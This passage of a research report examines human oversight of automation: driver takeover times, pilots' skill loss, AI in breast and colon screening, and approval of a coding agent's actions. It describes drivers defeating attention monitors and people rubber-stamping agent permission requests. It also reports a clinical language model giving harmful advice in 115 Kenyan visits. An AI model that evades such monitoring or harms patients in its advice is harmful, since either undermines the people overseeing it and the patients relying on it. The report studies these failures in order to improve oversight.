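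Most experiments put drivers in urgent situations, although many real handovers would be routine, such as leaving the motorway at a planned exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, had 26 people either watch the system or read a newspaper, then asked them to take control when nothing was wrong. These drivers took much longer than those in earlier research. Those who had been reading were slower, and their times varied more. Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* gives the range as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At the simulated speed of 70 mph, the slowest driver would have travelled about 800 metres before taking control.

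### Designing for the slowest drivers

The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the point where the car can no longer handle the situation. A budget equal to the average takeover time would be too short for a large share of drivers. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times have a long tail, with most drivers fairly quick and a few very slow.

Suppose half of all drivers respond within 2.5 seconds and the rest are spread along such a tail, giving an average of 2.8 seconds. These figures are invented but have a realistic shape (a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds):

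| Time budget | Distance at 120 km/h | Drivers per 1,000 who have not yet steered or braked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 100 m | 358 |
| 5 seconds | 167 m | 83 |
| 7 seconds | 233 m | 20 |
| 10 seconds | 333 m | 3 |

At a rate of about three in 1,000, a fleet that makes 100,000 handovers a day would have about 280 drivers a day who responded too late. The real rate is probably higher, because it includes drivers who have fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues say that such extreme cases may cause the accidents, and that their averages therefore can't show what time budget is safe.

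Drivers also need time to act well after they have taken over. Researchers have often used a time budget of 7 seconds, but Liang and colleagues cite studies in which this left drivers with a poor grasp of the situation. Researchers have recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, which on average allowed 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Regulators have also set legal minimums.

Very long time budgets have drawbacks too, since a driver who sees nothing wrong may dismiss an early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. With a 6-second buffer, the car might give 8 seconds' notice to a driver watching the road and 11 seconds' notice to one holding a phone.

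But a car can't warn the driver of a problem before identifying it. To give 11 seconds' warning at 120 km/h, it must identify the problem 367 metres ahead, which is easy for a motorway exit on a map but hard for debris behind a lorry. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes tests of two real cars in situations where their steering systems reached their limits. On average, one warned the driver 0.56 seconds before it left the lane and the other 0.47 seconds before, too late for a prediction of the driver's takeover time to help.

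### Simulators and real trips

Nearly all of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used simulators, and only five used a real car. A simulator lets researchers repeat the same dangerous scene exactly, but in some ways it makes drivers look faster than they would be on a real trip. Volunteers expect something to happen during the session, and in 92 of the studies they went through more than one condition. People respond about a second faster the second time, whereas a commuter might go months without a takeover request. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded.

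Volunteers may, however, take over more slowly in a simulator than on the road, because nobody can get hurt and they have less reason to hurry. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers. But manufacturers usually employ trained test drivers to watch the road in such cars, so this average is weak evidence of how quickly someone who is reading would take over.

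Experiments in traffic are still small and short. In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (2023), 30 people each received four requests to take over, after only five or six minutes of automated driving, so they had little time to become drowsy. Zhang and colleagues think simulators show the direction of an effect more reliably than its exact size. Holding a phone probably slows drivers in real traffic too, but not necessarily by 1.33 seconds.

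### Seeing the hazard and waiting for the car

Looking at the road isn't enough either, as researchers at Volvo and Chalmers University found on a test track near Gothenburg. In Victor, Tivesten and colleagues' *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), 76 drivers supervised a car that seemed to steer and control its own speed as it followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat was actually controlling it. The researchers told the drivers that the system had limits, gave examples such as objects in the lane, and instructed them to step in whenever necessary. Drivers who looked away too much received reminders.

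After half an hour without incident, the vehicle ahead suddenly changed lanes, revealing a garbage bag or an inflatable car about 60 metres (3 seconds) away. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object, even though they were looking at it.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed video of the 21 drivers who crashed. None braked, and about half never steered. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference. Nine of the 30 drivers under that rule crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who could let go.

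All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who said after the test that they had highly trusted the car to handle the situation. None of the 26 drivers with low trust crashed. Both groups had glimpsed the object earlier from the top of a rise, and both typically showed surprise more than 7 seconds before reaching it. So the high-trust drivers were no slower to notice the object, but they typically began to steer only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers.

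Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said they had expected the car to act. They had noticed the object and were watching it, but did not realise in time that they had to avoid it themselves. A driver who expects the car to brake has no reason to intervene while the car still has room to stop, and once it is clear that the car won't brake, there may be too little road left to avoid a crash.

The trust ratings may be unreliable because drivers gave them after the event. Someone who had just hit an inflatable car might have exaggerated their earlier trust to explain why they did nothing. Many of the drivers who avoided the object had expected the car to act or been unsure whether it would, so expecting it to act didn't always lead to a crash.

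The car in this test never issued a takeover request, so drivers had to work out that they should take over. In a later test of the same scenario, the car was supposed to drive itself and issued a takeover request before the object appeared, and nobody crashed. A clear request can therefore correct the driver's expectation. But the car can issue one only if it detects the problem, and the original scenario was dangerous because the car failed to detect it.

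### What pilots forget

An airline pilot usually has more time to take over than a driver, and a colleague to help. But an autopilot often disconnects because something else has already gone wrong, as on Air France 447, where the airspeed readings had failed. The surprised pilot then has to fly by hand while working out which instruments are reliable.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested how well 16 Boeing 747 pilots had kept their manual flying skills. The pilots flew a full-scale simulator with different amounts of automation. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with the autopilot switched off and without the flight director, which shows pilots what control movements to make.

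The pilots were a little rusty at flying by hand, but they still scanned the instruments and controlled the aircraft reasonably well. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with flying by hand. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one pilot made no significant errors. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing if they couldn't see the runway, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude.

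The researchers then gave the pilots false instrument readings and secretly disabled the warnings that would have identified the fault. Nearly all the pilots said aloud that something was wrong. But when the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 followed them until the stall warning went off, a sign that the wings were close to losing lift. Most responded by lowering the nose, but only five also added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

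Bainbridge expected both manual skill and knowledge to fade under automation. These results suggest that losing knowledge is the bigger problem, at least for pilots who once learned to fly by hand very well. Later generations of pilots who never reach that standard might lose more. The study can't show how much skill its pilots had lost, because it didn't test them earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who flew without automation.

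Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). One explanation is that following what the automation does helps pilots keep their skills, but less capable pilots may also be more easily distracted. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling readings did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. If so, training with unannounced and unfamiliar faults might prepare pilots better, since they would have to diagnose the problem as well as carry out a procedure.

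### Designs that make handover safer

Warning drivers in stages can help them. In a simulator experiment with 41 drivers, the car asked them to watch the road 12 seconds before a pedestrian crossing. If it then detected pedestrians, it requested a takeover 7 seconds later. Drivers who received the early request responded to the takeover request faster and kept a larger safety margin than those who received only the takeover request. But when the car did not request a takeover even though people were crossing, drivers responded later and less safely. Some had apparently learned to wait for the takeover request, much as the Volvo drivers waited for the car to brake.

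A car can also monitor whether its driver is ready. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) found three early signs of who would crash in the Volvo tests: looking at the road too little, staring fixedly at the road ahead, and responding slowly to reminders. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road too little during the half-hour before. A car could use these signs to warn a driver, or to slow down, long before an emergency. However, the researchers found the signs in drivers whose results they already knew, so they would still need to test whether the signs predict crashes among new drivers.

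Gradual transfer of steering is meant to prevent drivers from swerving when they suddenly get full control. The car gives up control of the wheel over a few seconds as the driver takes over. This could soften an over-correction, but it could also resist a driver who needs to swerve. Gradual transfer isn't among the 18 features that Zhang and colleagues examined, so their meta-analysis can't show whether it helps.

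Other designs keep the driver partly engaged throughout. Requiring hands on the wheel did not help the Volvo drivers, but it may help with other failures. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a study in which people who ignored reminders to look at the road then had to hold the wheel, and more of them intervened successfully when the car drifted out of its lane.

In a more radical design, the person drives and the automation steps in only when the person is distracted. In a simulator experiment with 91 people, those who supervised automated driving were more distracted and failed to respond to more hazards than those who drove with this kind of back-up. The design avoids most handovers to an unprepared driver, but it gives up the main attraction of an automated car, which is not having to drive.

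Training is cheaper than any of these. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which short training kept novices' takeover times within safe limits. The evidence here does not show how long that benefit lasts for someone who then goes a year without a takeover request.

These measures all reduce the number of slow responses without eliminating them, so designers must also plan for a driver who never responds. The car can slow down and stop by itself. From 120 km/h, gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared takes about 17 seconds and 280 metres, and the car has to steer safely throughout. A stationary car in a motorway lane is also a hazard to others. Wu and colleagues warn that if many cars stopped at the same time, for example in a sudden snowstorm, they could cause congestion or further accidents.

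### Should designers remove handover altogether?

Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either build automation that doesn't rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver must stay active. The case for not relying on the driver gets stronger as automation improves, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. No reasonable time budget is long enough for a sleeping driver to wake up and take over. If the car must be able to stop safely without a driver, safety doesn't have to depend on an urgent handover.

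But people also prevent accidents. In the Volvo test, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided an object that the car did not respond to. Without a driver, the same car would have crashed in every run instead of 28% of them. Removing handover improves safety only if the new car handles such situations better than the driver did.

This makes the car more expensive, because it needs back-up sensors, brakes and steering to stop after a fault. It can also operate only where it can always reach a safe place. Its passengers may be stranded on a hard shoulder because of roadworks that a human driver could have passed, and someone then has to collect them or guide the car remotely.

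A compromise is to keep handovers but remove the deadline. The car could offer control well before a motorway exit, and park at the next service area if the driver didn't respond. The driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment who needed 25.7 seconds to take over would then have caused no danger. This works for limits the car can foresee, but the car would still have to handle sudden hazards without the driver.

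Removing handover is harder in aviation, because an aircraft can't pull over. *Human-AI Teaming – Challenges from a Practitioner's Perspective* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) explains that the European regulator EASA already has a category for AI systems whose decisions people cannot override, which could be used when human oversight is lost. To replace the pilot entirely, such a system would have to find an airport and land there, even when the fault that disconnected the autopilot had also given the system false airspeed readings.

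## Field trials and skill loss in medicine

A simulator session lasts a few hours, too short to show whether people lose skills they no longer use. Field trials in hospitals can follow the same doctors for months. They also involve real patients, so a missed cancer has consequences, and the AI makes mistakes only as often as it does in ordinary use.

By contrast, *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases, which researchers had selected to include many AI errors. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they could see the AI's prompts. Like the earlier experiments on wrong advice, this one can't show how the AI would affect a real screening programme.

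### A screening trial with 106,000 women

Researchers in Sweden measured the overall effect in a trial called MASAI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women either to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

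In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. Mammograms with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores went to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
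| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Women in the AI group had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers aimed to show that AI would not increase these cancers by more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard.

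The AI also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. If workload means the number of readings, roughly one mammogram in eight still went to two radiologists.

With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. The rise in sensitivity therefore doesn't mean that radiologists missed far fewer dangerous cancers. On these figures, most of the extra cancers would have surfaced later or never caused any trouble. Early detection may save the lives of some women with slow-growing cancers, but it leads to unnecessary treatment when the cancer is harmless. The trial did not measure how often each happened, or whether fewer women died.

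### Why the trial can't show synergy

MASAI divided the work between the AI and the radiologists by using the AI's risk score to determine how many radiologists read each mammogram. If the AI had only given advice, two radiologists would still have read every mammogram and the workload would not have fallen. The AI also advised the radiologists by marking mammograms. Because the trial introduced the marks and the risk scores together, it can't show how much each contributed to the extra cancers found.

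The results show augmentation, since screening with AI found more cancers than two radiologists did without it. They can't show synergy, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the AI alone.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared an AI with the first human reader at five British screening services. The AI found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the human found 7.54, but the AI would have recalled 6.5% of women for further tests, compared with 5.5% for the human. That is about ten extra recalls and fewer than two extra cancers per 1,000 women. If the Swedish trial had included an AI-only group, the AI might also have matched the radiologists on cancers found but caused more false alarms.

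Researchers could estimate this without leaving any woman's result to the AI, by recording what it would have decided on each mammogram. But they would probably underestimate the AI, because if it flagged a cancer and the radiologists dismissed the flag, nobody would know the AI was right unless the cancer was diagnosed later.

### Colonoscopy after AI arrives

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The best-known evidence for such a loss, often called deskilling, comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) inspects the large bowel with a camera. AI software draws a box on the screen around possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the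 doctor finds at least one adenoma.

AI raises this rate in most trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. But AI made no significant difference in a trial at Zhou's own hospital.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI software in late 2021, after which it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations from roughly the three months before the introduction with those on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to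 the software.

The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI (22.4%). The fall was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about six per 100 examinations. This is only slightly reassuring, because these adenomas are so uncommon that the study could have missed a fall of almost half.

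### Was it the AI?

A before-and-after study can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, pointed out that the workload also grew, from 795 examinations before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those with and without AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but nobody can check this because the study did not report how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching.

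The patients examined after the introduction were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex did not make the fall any smaller. By a rough calculation from the published odds ratio, the adjusted fall would be from 28.4% to about 21.5%. However, the researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so other differences may remain.

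The results on days with AI don't show why detection fell. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů* reports a detection rate of 25.3% on those days, which is also below the rate before the AI was introduced. Heavier workloads could have lowered detection both with and without AI. So could a habit of waiting for the software's box to appear, if the software did not fully make up for the doctors' reduced searching.

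Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues makes this plausible, since people's eyes moved less across colonoscopy videos when the AI was on. If doctors carry that habit over to AI-free days, they will miss adenomas they could still recognise. The result for the patient is the same, but a habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

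### A Norwegian test

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
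|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI. Three of the experienced endoscopists got worse and three got better. For this group, the plausible change in the odds of finding a polyp ranged from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. Budzyń and colleagues had estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, with a plausible range of 11% to 47%. The two ranges overlap, so the studies don't necessarily contradict each other.

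The Polish and Norwegian studies also tested different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. The Norwegian measure also left out the smallest polyps, although much of the AI's benefit in an earlier trial came from adenomas of 5 millimetres or less. If doctors had stopped searching for the smallest polyps, the Norwegian trial could have missed it. The experienced Norwegian doctors had gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

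The inexperienced doctors are harder to judge because they were still learning. By the final phase they had been in the study for an average of about two years, so growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline.

Training with AI may even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better, but the study included only six doctors.

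The Polish study is a good reason to look for skill loss, but it is weak evidence that AI caused any, and nobody has shown that such a loss lasts.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

A language model can comment on a whole consultation, so its advice is harder to check than a box around a polyp. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested such a tool at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without it. The tool read the officer's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice. It used GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

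The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

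The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of those in the other group. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

Officers with the tool wrote better notes, and expert reviewers were more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may have been in the records rather than the care. The tool did not significantly improve prescribing of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or the treatment of high blood pressure.

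Reviewers also examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had shown a red signal, and rated its advice as mostly or definitely safe in 92% of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the officer's choice unjustified in 716 cases. At most 195 of those choices could have followed the advice fully, so officers ignored some or all of it in at least 521, which makes too little reliance on the tool a bigger problem here than too much.

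Officers sometimes followed bad advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records from the same number of Kenyan clinics in 2024. The tool made a harmful recommendation in 115 of these visits, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final record. In 118 visits, officers fully removed a risk that had been in their original notes. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that a follow-up review found no resulting harm to patients.

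An earlier, larger study was more encouraging. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered nearly 40,000 visits in the same network and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. Fewer errors should eventually help patients, but many patients in primary care recover even after a mistake, so a trial needs to be very large to detect the benefit.

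### Measuring the skill that remains

AI can improve patients' care while the doctors who use it get worse at working alone. In an invented example, endoscopists find adenomas in 30 of 100 patients by themselves and in 36 with AI. After a year, they still find 36 with it but only 25 without it. If the AI is available for 95% of examinations, they find adenomas in about 35.5 of 100 patients on average, which is still more than the 30 they found before using AI. But patients are worse off if they are examined when the software is down, or by a doctor who has moved to a hospital without it.

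A hospital that measured only examinations with AI would see a steady 36 and miss the loss. Researchers who compared the same doctors with and without AI after that year would count the loss as a benefit of AI, crediting it with 11 extra patients per 100 instead of 6. Budzyń and colleagues raised the possibility that this had happened in earlier trials, but Zhou notes that it is hard to check without knowing whether the doctors in the comparison groups had already used AI.

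To detect skill loss, hospitals would need to keep some randomly chosen days free of AI for years after introducing it. They would also need a comparison group without AI, so that a change in season or workload would affect both groups. They could create one by introducing the software at different centres in random order. Recording the time spent on each examination would help show whether doctors were searching less.

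This would work for groups of doctors but not for individuals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, researchers would need about 820 examinations done without AI before it was introduced and another 820 done without it afterwards. A doctor who did ten a week would take more than a year and a half to complete each set.

A yearly test on recorded examinations with known answers, taken without AI, would be a more practical way to check individual doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes evaluating audits of unaided skill as a safety measure, although nobody has yet shown that they protect patients. People try harder when they know they are being tested, so the test would measure how well doctors can perform, while AI-free days would show their usual performance. A doctor who did well on the recordings but found fewer adenomas on AI-free days would probably still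 have the skill but be searching less carefully.

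## Records of use: driving automation and software agents

Volunteers in a driving simulator know that something is about to happen, so researchers study ordinary driving by lending people cars fitted with cameras and sensors and recording weeks of their trips. Companies that make AI agents have similar records, because their software logs each time a user approves or interrupts the agent's work.

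### A month with partial automation

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, ran two of these studies with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Both were of level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise constantly.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study in which 29 people each drove a Volvo for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used their phones more when the automation was on than when they drove unassisted. Volvo updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The first two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group changed little, but its members were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system. In an earlier study, described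 in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start.

These comparisons don't show how much of the distraction the automation caused, because drivers choose when to switch it on. Some may switch it on so they can eat, and the cameras didn't record why they did it. The rise over the month is better evidence that using the system changes behaviour, since the same people drove the same car throughout.

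### Steering torque

In the second study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month. At that time, Tesla's Autopilot checked drivers' attention only with a torque sensor, which measures the turning force a driver's hands put on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no force for a short time, the car displayed a reminder, which the driver could clear by nudging the wheel. If the driver did nothing, the warnings escalated until the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

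A torque sensor can't detect a hand that rests on the wheel without turning it, and about half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. The sensor can also fail to detect distraction, because a driver who is reading a message can nudge the wheel without looking up.

The volunteers triggered 3,858 warnings in just over 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned the timing of the warnings, so the fall in escalated warnings, seen alone, could be mistaken for greater attention. Around the reminders, they looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often than before, and they let go again sooner once a reminder stopped. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were so few drivers,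 one of whom accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

### Cameras

A camera facing the driver can track the head and eyes, so a driver can no longer pass as attentive just by nudging the wheel. For IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, a test driver looked away from the road while holding a foam block in both hands. Lexus's system began warning the driver after 4 seconds and slowing the car after 16. Seven other systems did not give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a visual warning, within 15 seconds, the time a car at 120 km/h takes to travel 500 metres.

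IIHS engineers also block the camera and obscure the driver's face to see how each system responds, according to Automotive Fleet. Some drivers wear sunglasses to hide their eyes or cover the camera with a doll's head or a photograph of themselves, according to *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (2026). It also reports that NBC found at least 43 videos of Tesla owners sleeping or otherwise distracted while using Full Self-Driving (FSD), which is a level 2 system despite its name. One owner who admitted sleeping at the wheel explained that the system had got better. The videos can't show how common this is, because people are more likely to film and share unusual behaviour.

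Cameras can also miss ordinary distraction. Both Ford systems that IIHS tested met its alert requirements. But Skores (2026) reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes and found that Ford's monitoring had missed glances away from the road. A test driver who stares away for many seconds is probably easier to detect than a driver who keeps glancing at a navigation screen.

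Neither of the month-long studies compared a camera with a torque sensor, so the case for cameras rests mainly on their ability to detect where the driver is looking, which a torque sensor can't do. That is still a strong argument. But even a perfect camera couldn't detect whether the driver understands the scene, and the drivers who hit an object on Volvo's test track had been looking straight at it.

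### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents enough crashes to make up for driver distraction. Its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, compared insurance claims for cars with different equipment. Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding partial automation brought no further reduction for the Rogues and no statistically significant reduction for BMWs.

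Insurance claims cover all driving, though, so a benefit from the automation could be hard to see in them. If drivers used the automation for a tenth of their driving and it halved their claims in that tenth, their total claims would fall by only 5%.

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore analysed police-reported crashes on different kinds of road, in *Convenience or safety system?* (2024). Rogues with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, had 54% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features. Rogues with partial automation had 62% fewer, so the automation seemed at first to help.

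But the apparent benefit was just as large on slower roads, where the automation does much less, so some other feature of the cars or their drivers probably explains it. Better headlights are one candidate, because Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have them and the differences were greatest in the dark. Among BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on the lane-departure crashes that Cicchino examined.

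Neither analysis could show whether the system was on when a car crashed. The cars were also five to eleven years old, so newer systems may do better. An overall effect near zero could mean that the automation prevents some crashes while distracted drivers cause others.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* found 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles, a lower rate than for human drivers. Waymo's cars differ from a Nissan in many ways besides having no driver, so this doesn't prove that removing the driver made them safer, but it does show that a low crash rate is possible without a person supervising.

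### Supervised and hands-free driving in late 2026

Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers had covered a billion miles with Ford's supervised hands-free system by autumn 2026. That total shows how much people use the system, but not how safe it is. Researchers would also need to know how many crashes happened on those miles and on similar miles driven without BlueCruise. The NTSB found that no federal rule requires supervised driving systems to record data during a crash, so manufacturers often can't report crashes properly.

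Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of figures supporting its request for exemptions from European rules, reports 99% fewer minor collisions during motorway lane changes in Teslas using FSD than in Teslas driven manually. This figure covers the car and its supervising driver together, so it can't show how often the driver prevented a collision.

Tesla also reports that, of 513 million lane changes, only 2.5% had a warning from its monitoring system in the 7 seconds before, and takes this as evidence that drivers were attentive. That is still nearly 13 million lane changes, and a driver who fools the camera may trigger no warnings.

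The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is still investigating whether Tesla's FSD recognises when glare or dust impairs its cameras and warns the driver appropriately. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that NHTSA stepped up the inquiry, which covers about 3.2 million Teslas, in March 2026. In September a member of Congress asked NHTSA whether Tesla does enough to prevent misuse.

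*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes how redactions limit what the public can learn from the regulator's crash records. Even a complete record that Full Self-Driving (FSD) was in use wouldn't establish what caused a crash. In one fatal crash, investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden the system, according to *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026).

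### Approving a software agent's actions

A software engineer who supervises an AI agent faces a similar problem, but has usually had to approve its actions one by one. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

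A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests. Suppose two engineers each receive 1,000 requests, of which 5 are dangerous and 25 are harmless but unwanted. The first reads everything and rejects those 30, while the second rejects 30 at random. Both approve 97% of requests, but the second will probably catch none of the dangerous ones.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers to find out how carefully people check permission requests. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automated checker, which Anthropic was about to make the default for many users, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

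The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, just 6 more than the checker alone, so the testers added almost nothing on this task.

Early in a session, testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they rejected about 5%. Anthropic calls this kind of decline "approval fatigue". Testers who click without reading may also get through more requests, which could explain some of the decline.

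The experiment supports a product change that Anthropic wanted to make, and its testers risked little because they weren't working on their own code. Engineers protecting a real database might read more carefully. The automated checker also did slightly worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

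### Supervision or complacency?

Experienced users of Claude Code auto-approve its actions more often than newer users do, and they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of the agent's work from start to stop.

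This can be a sensible change. Suppose an agent needs 40 commands to fix a bug. A beginner who approves each one can reject the command that would cause trouble, so she rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced engineer lets the agent run without approving each command, watches the test results and steps in if it starts editing the wrong file. She interrupts more often than the beginner, but may catch as many errors with less effort. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) treats real-time monitoring and steering as forms of oversight in their own right, alongside auditing an agent's work afterwards. Anthropic also interprets its data as a sign of active monitoring.

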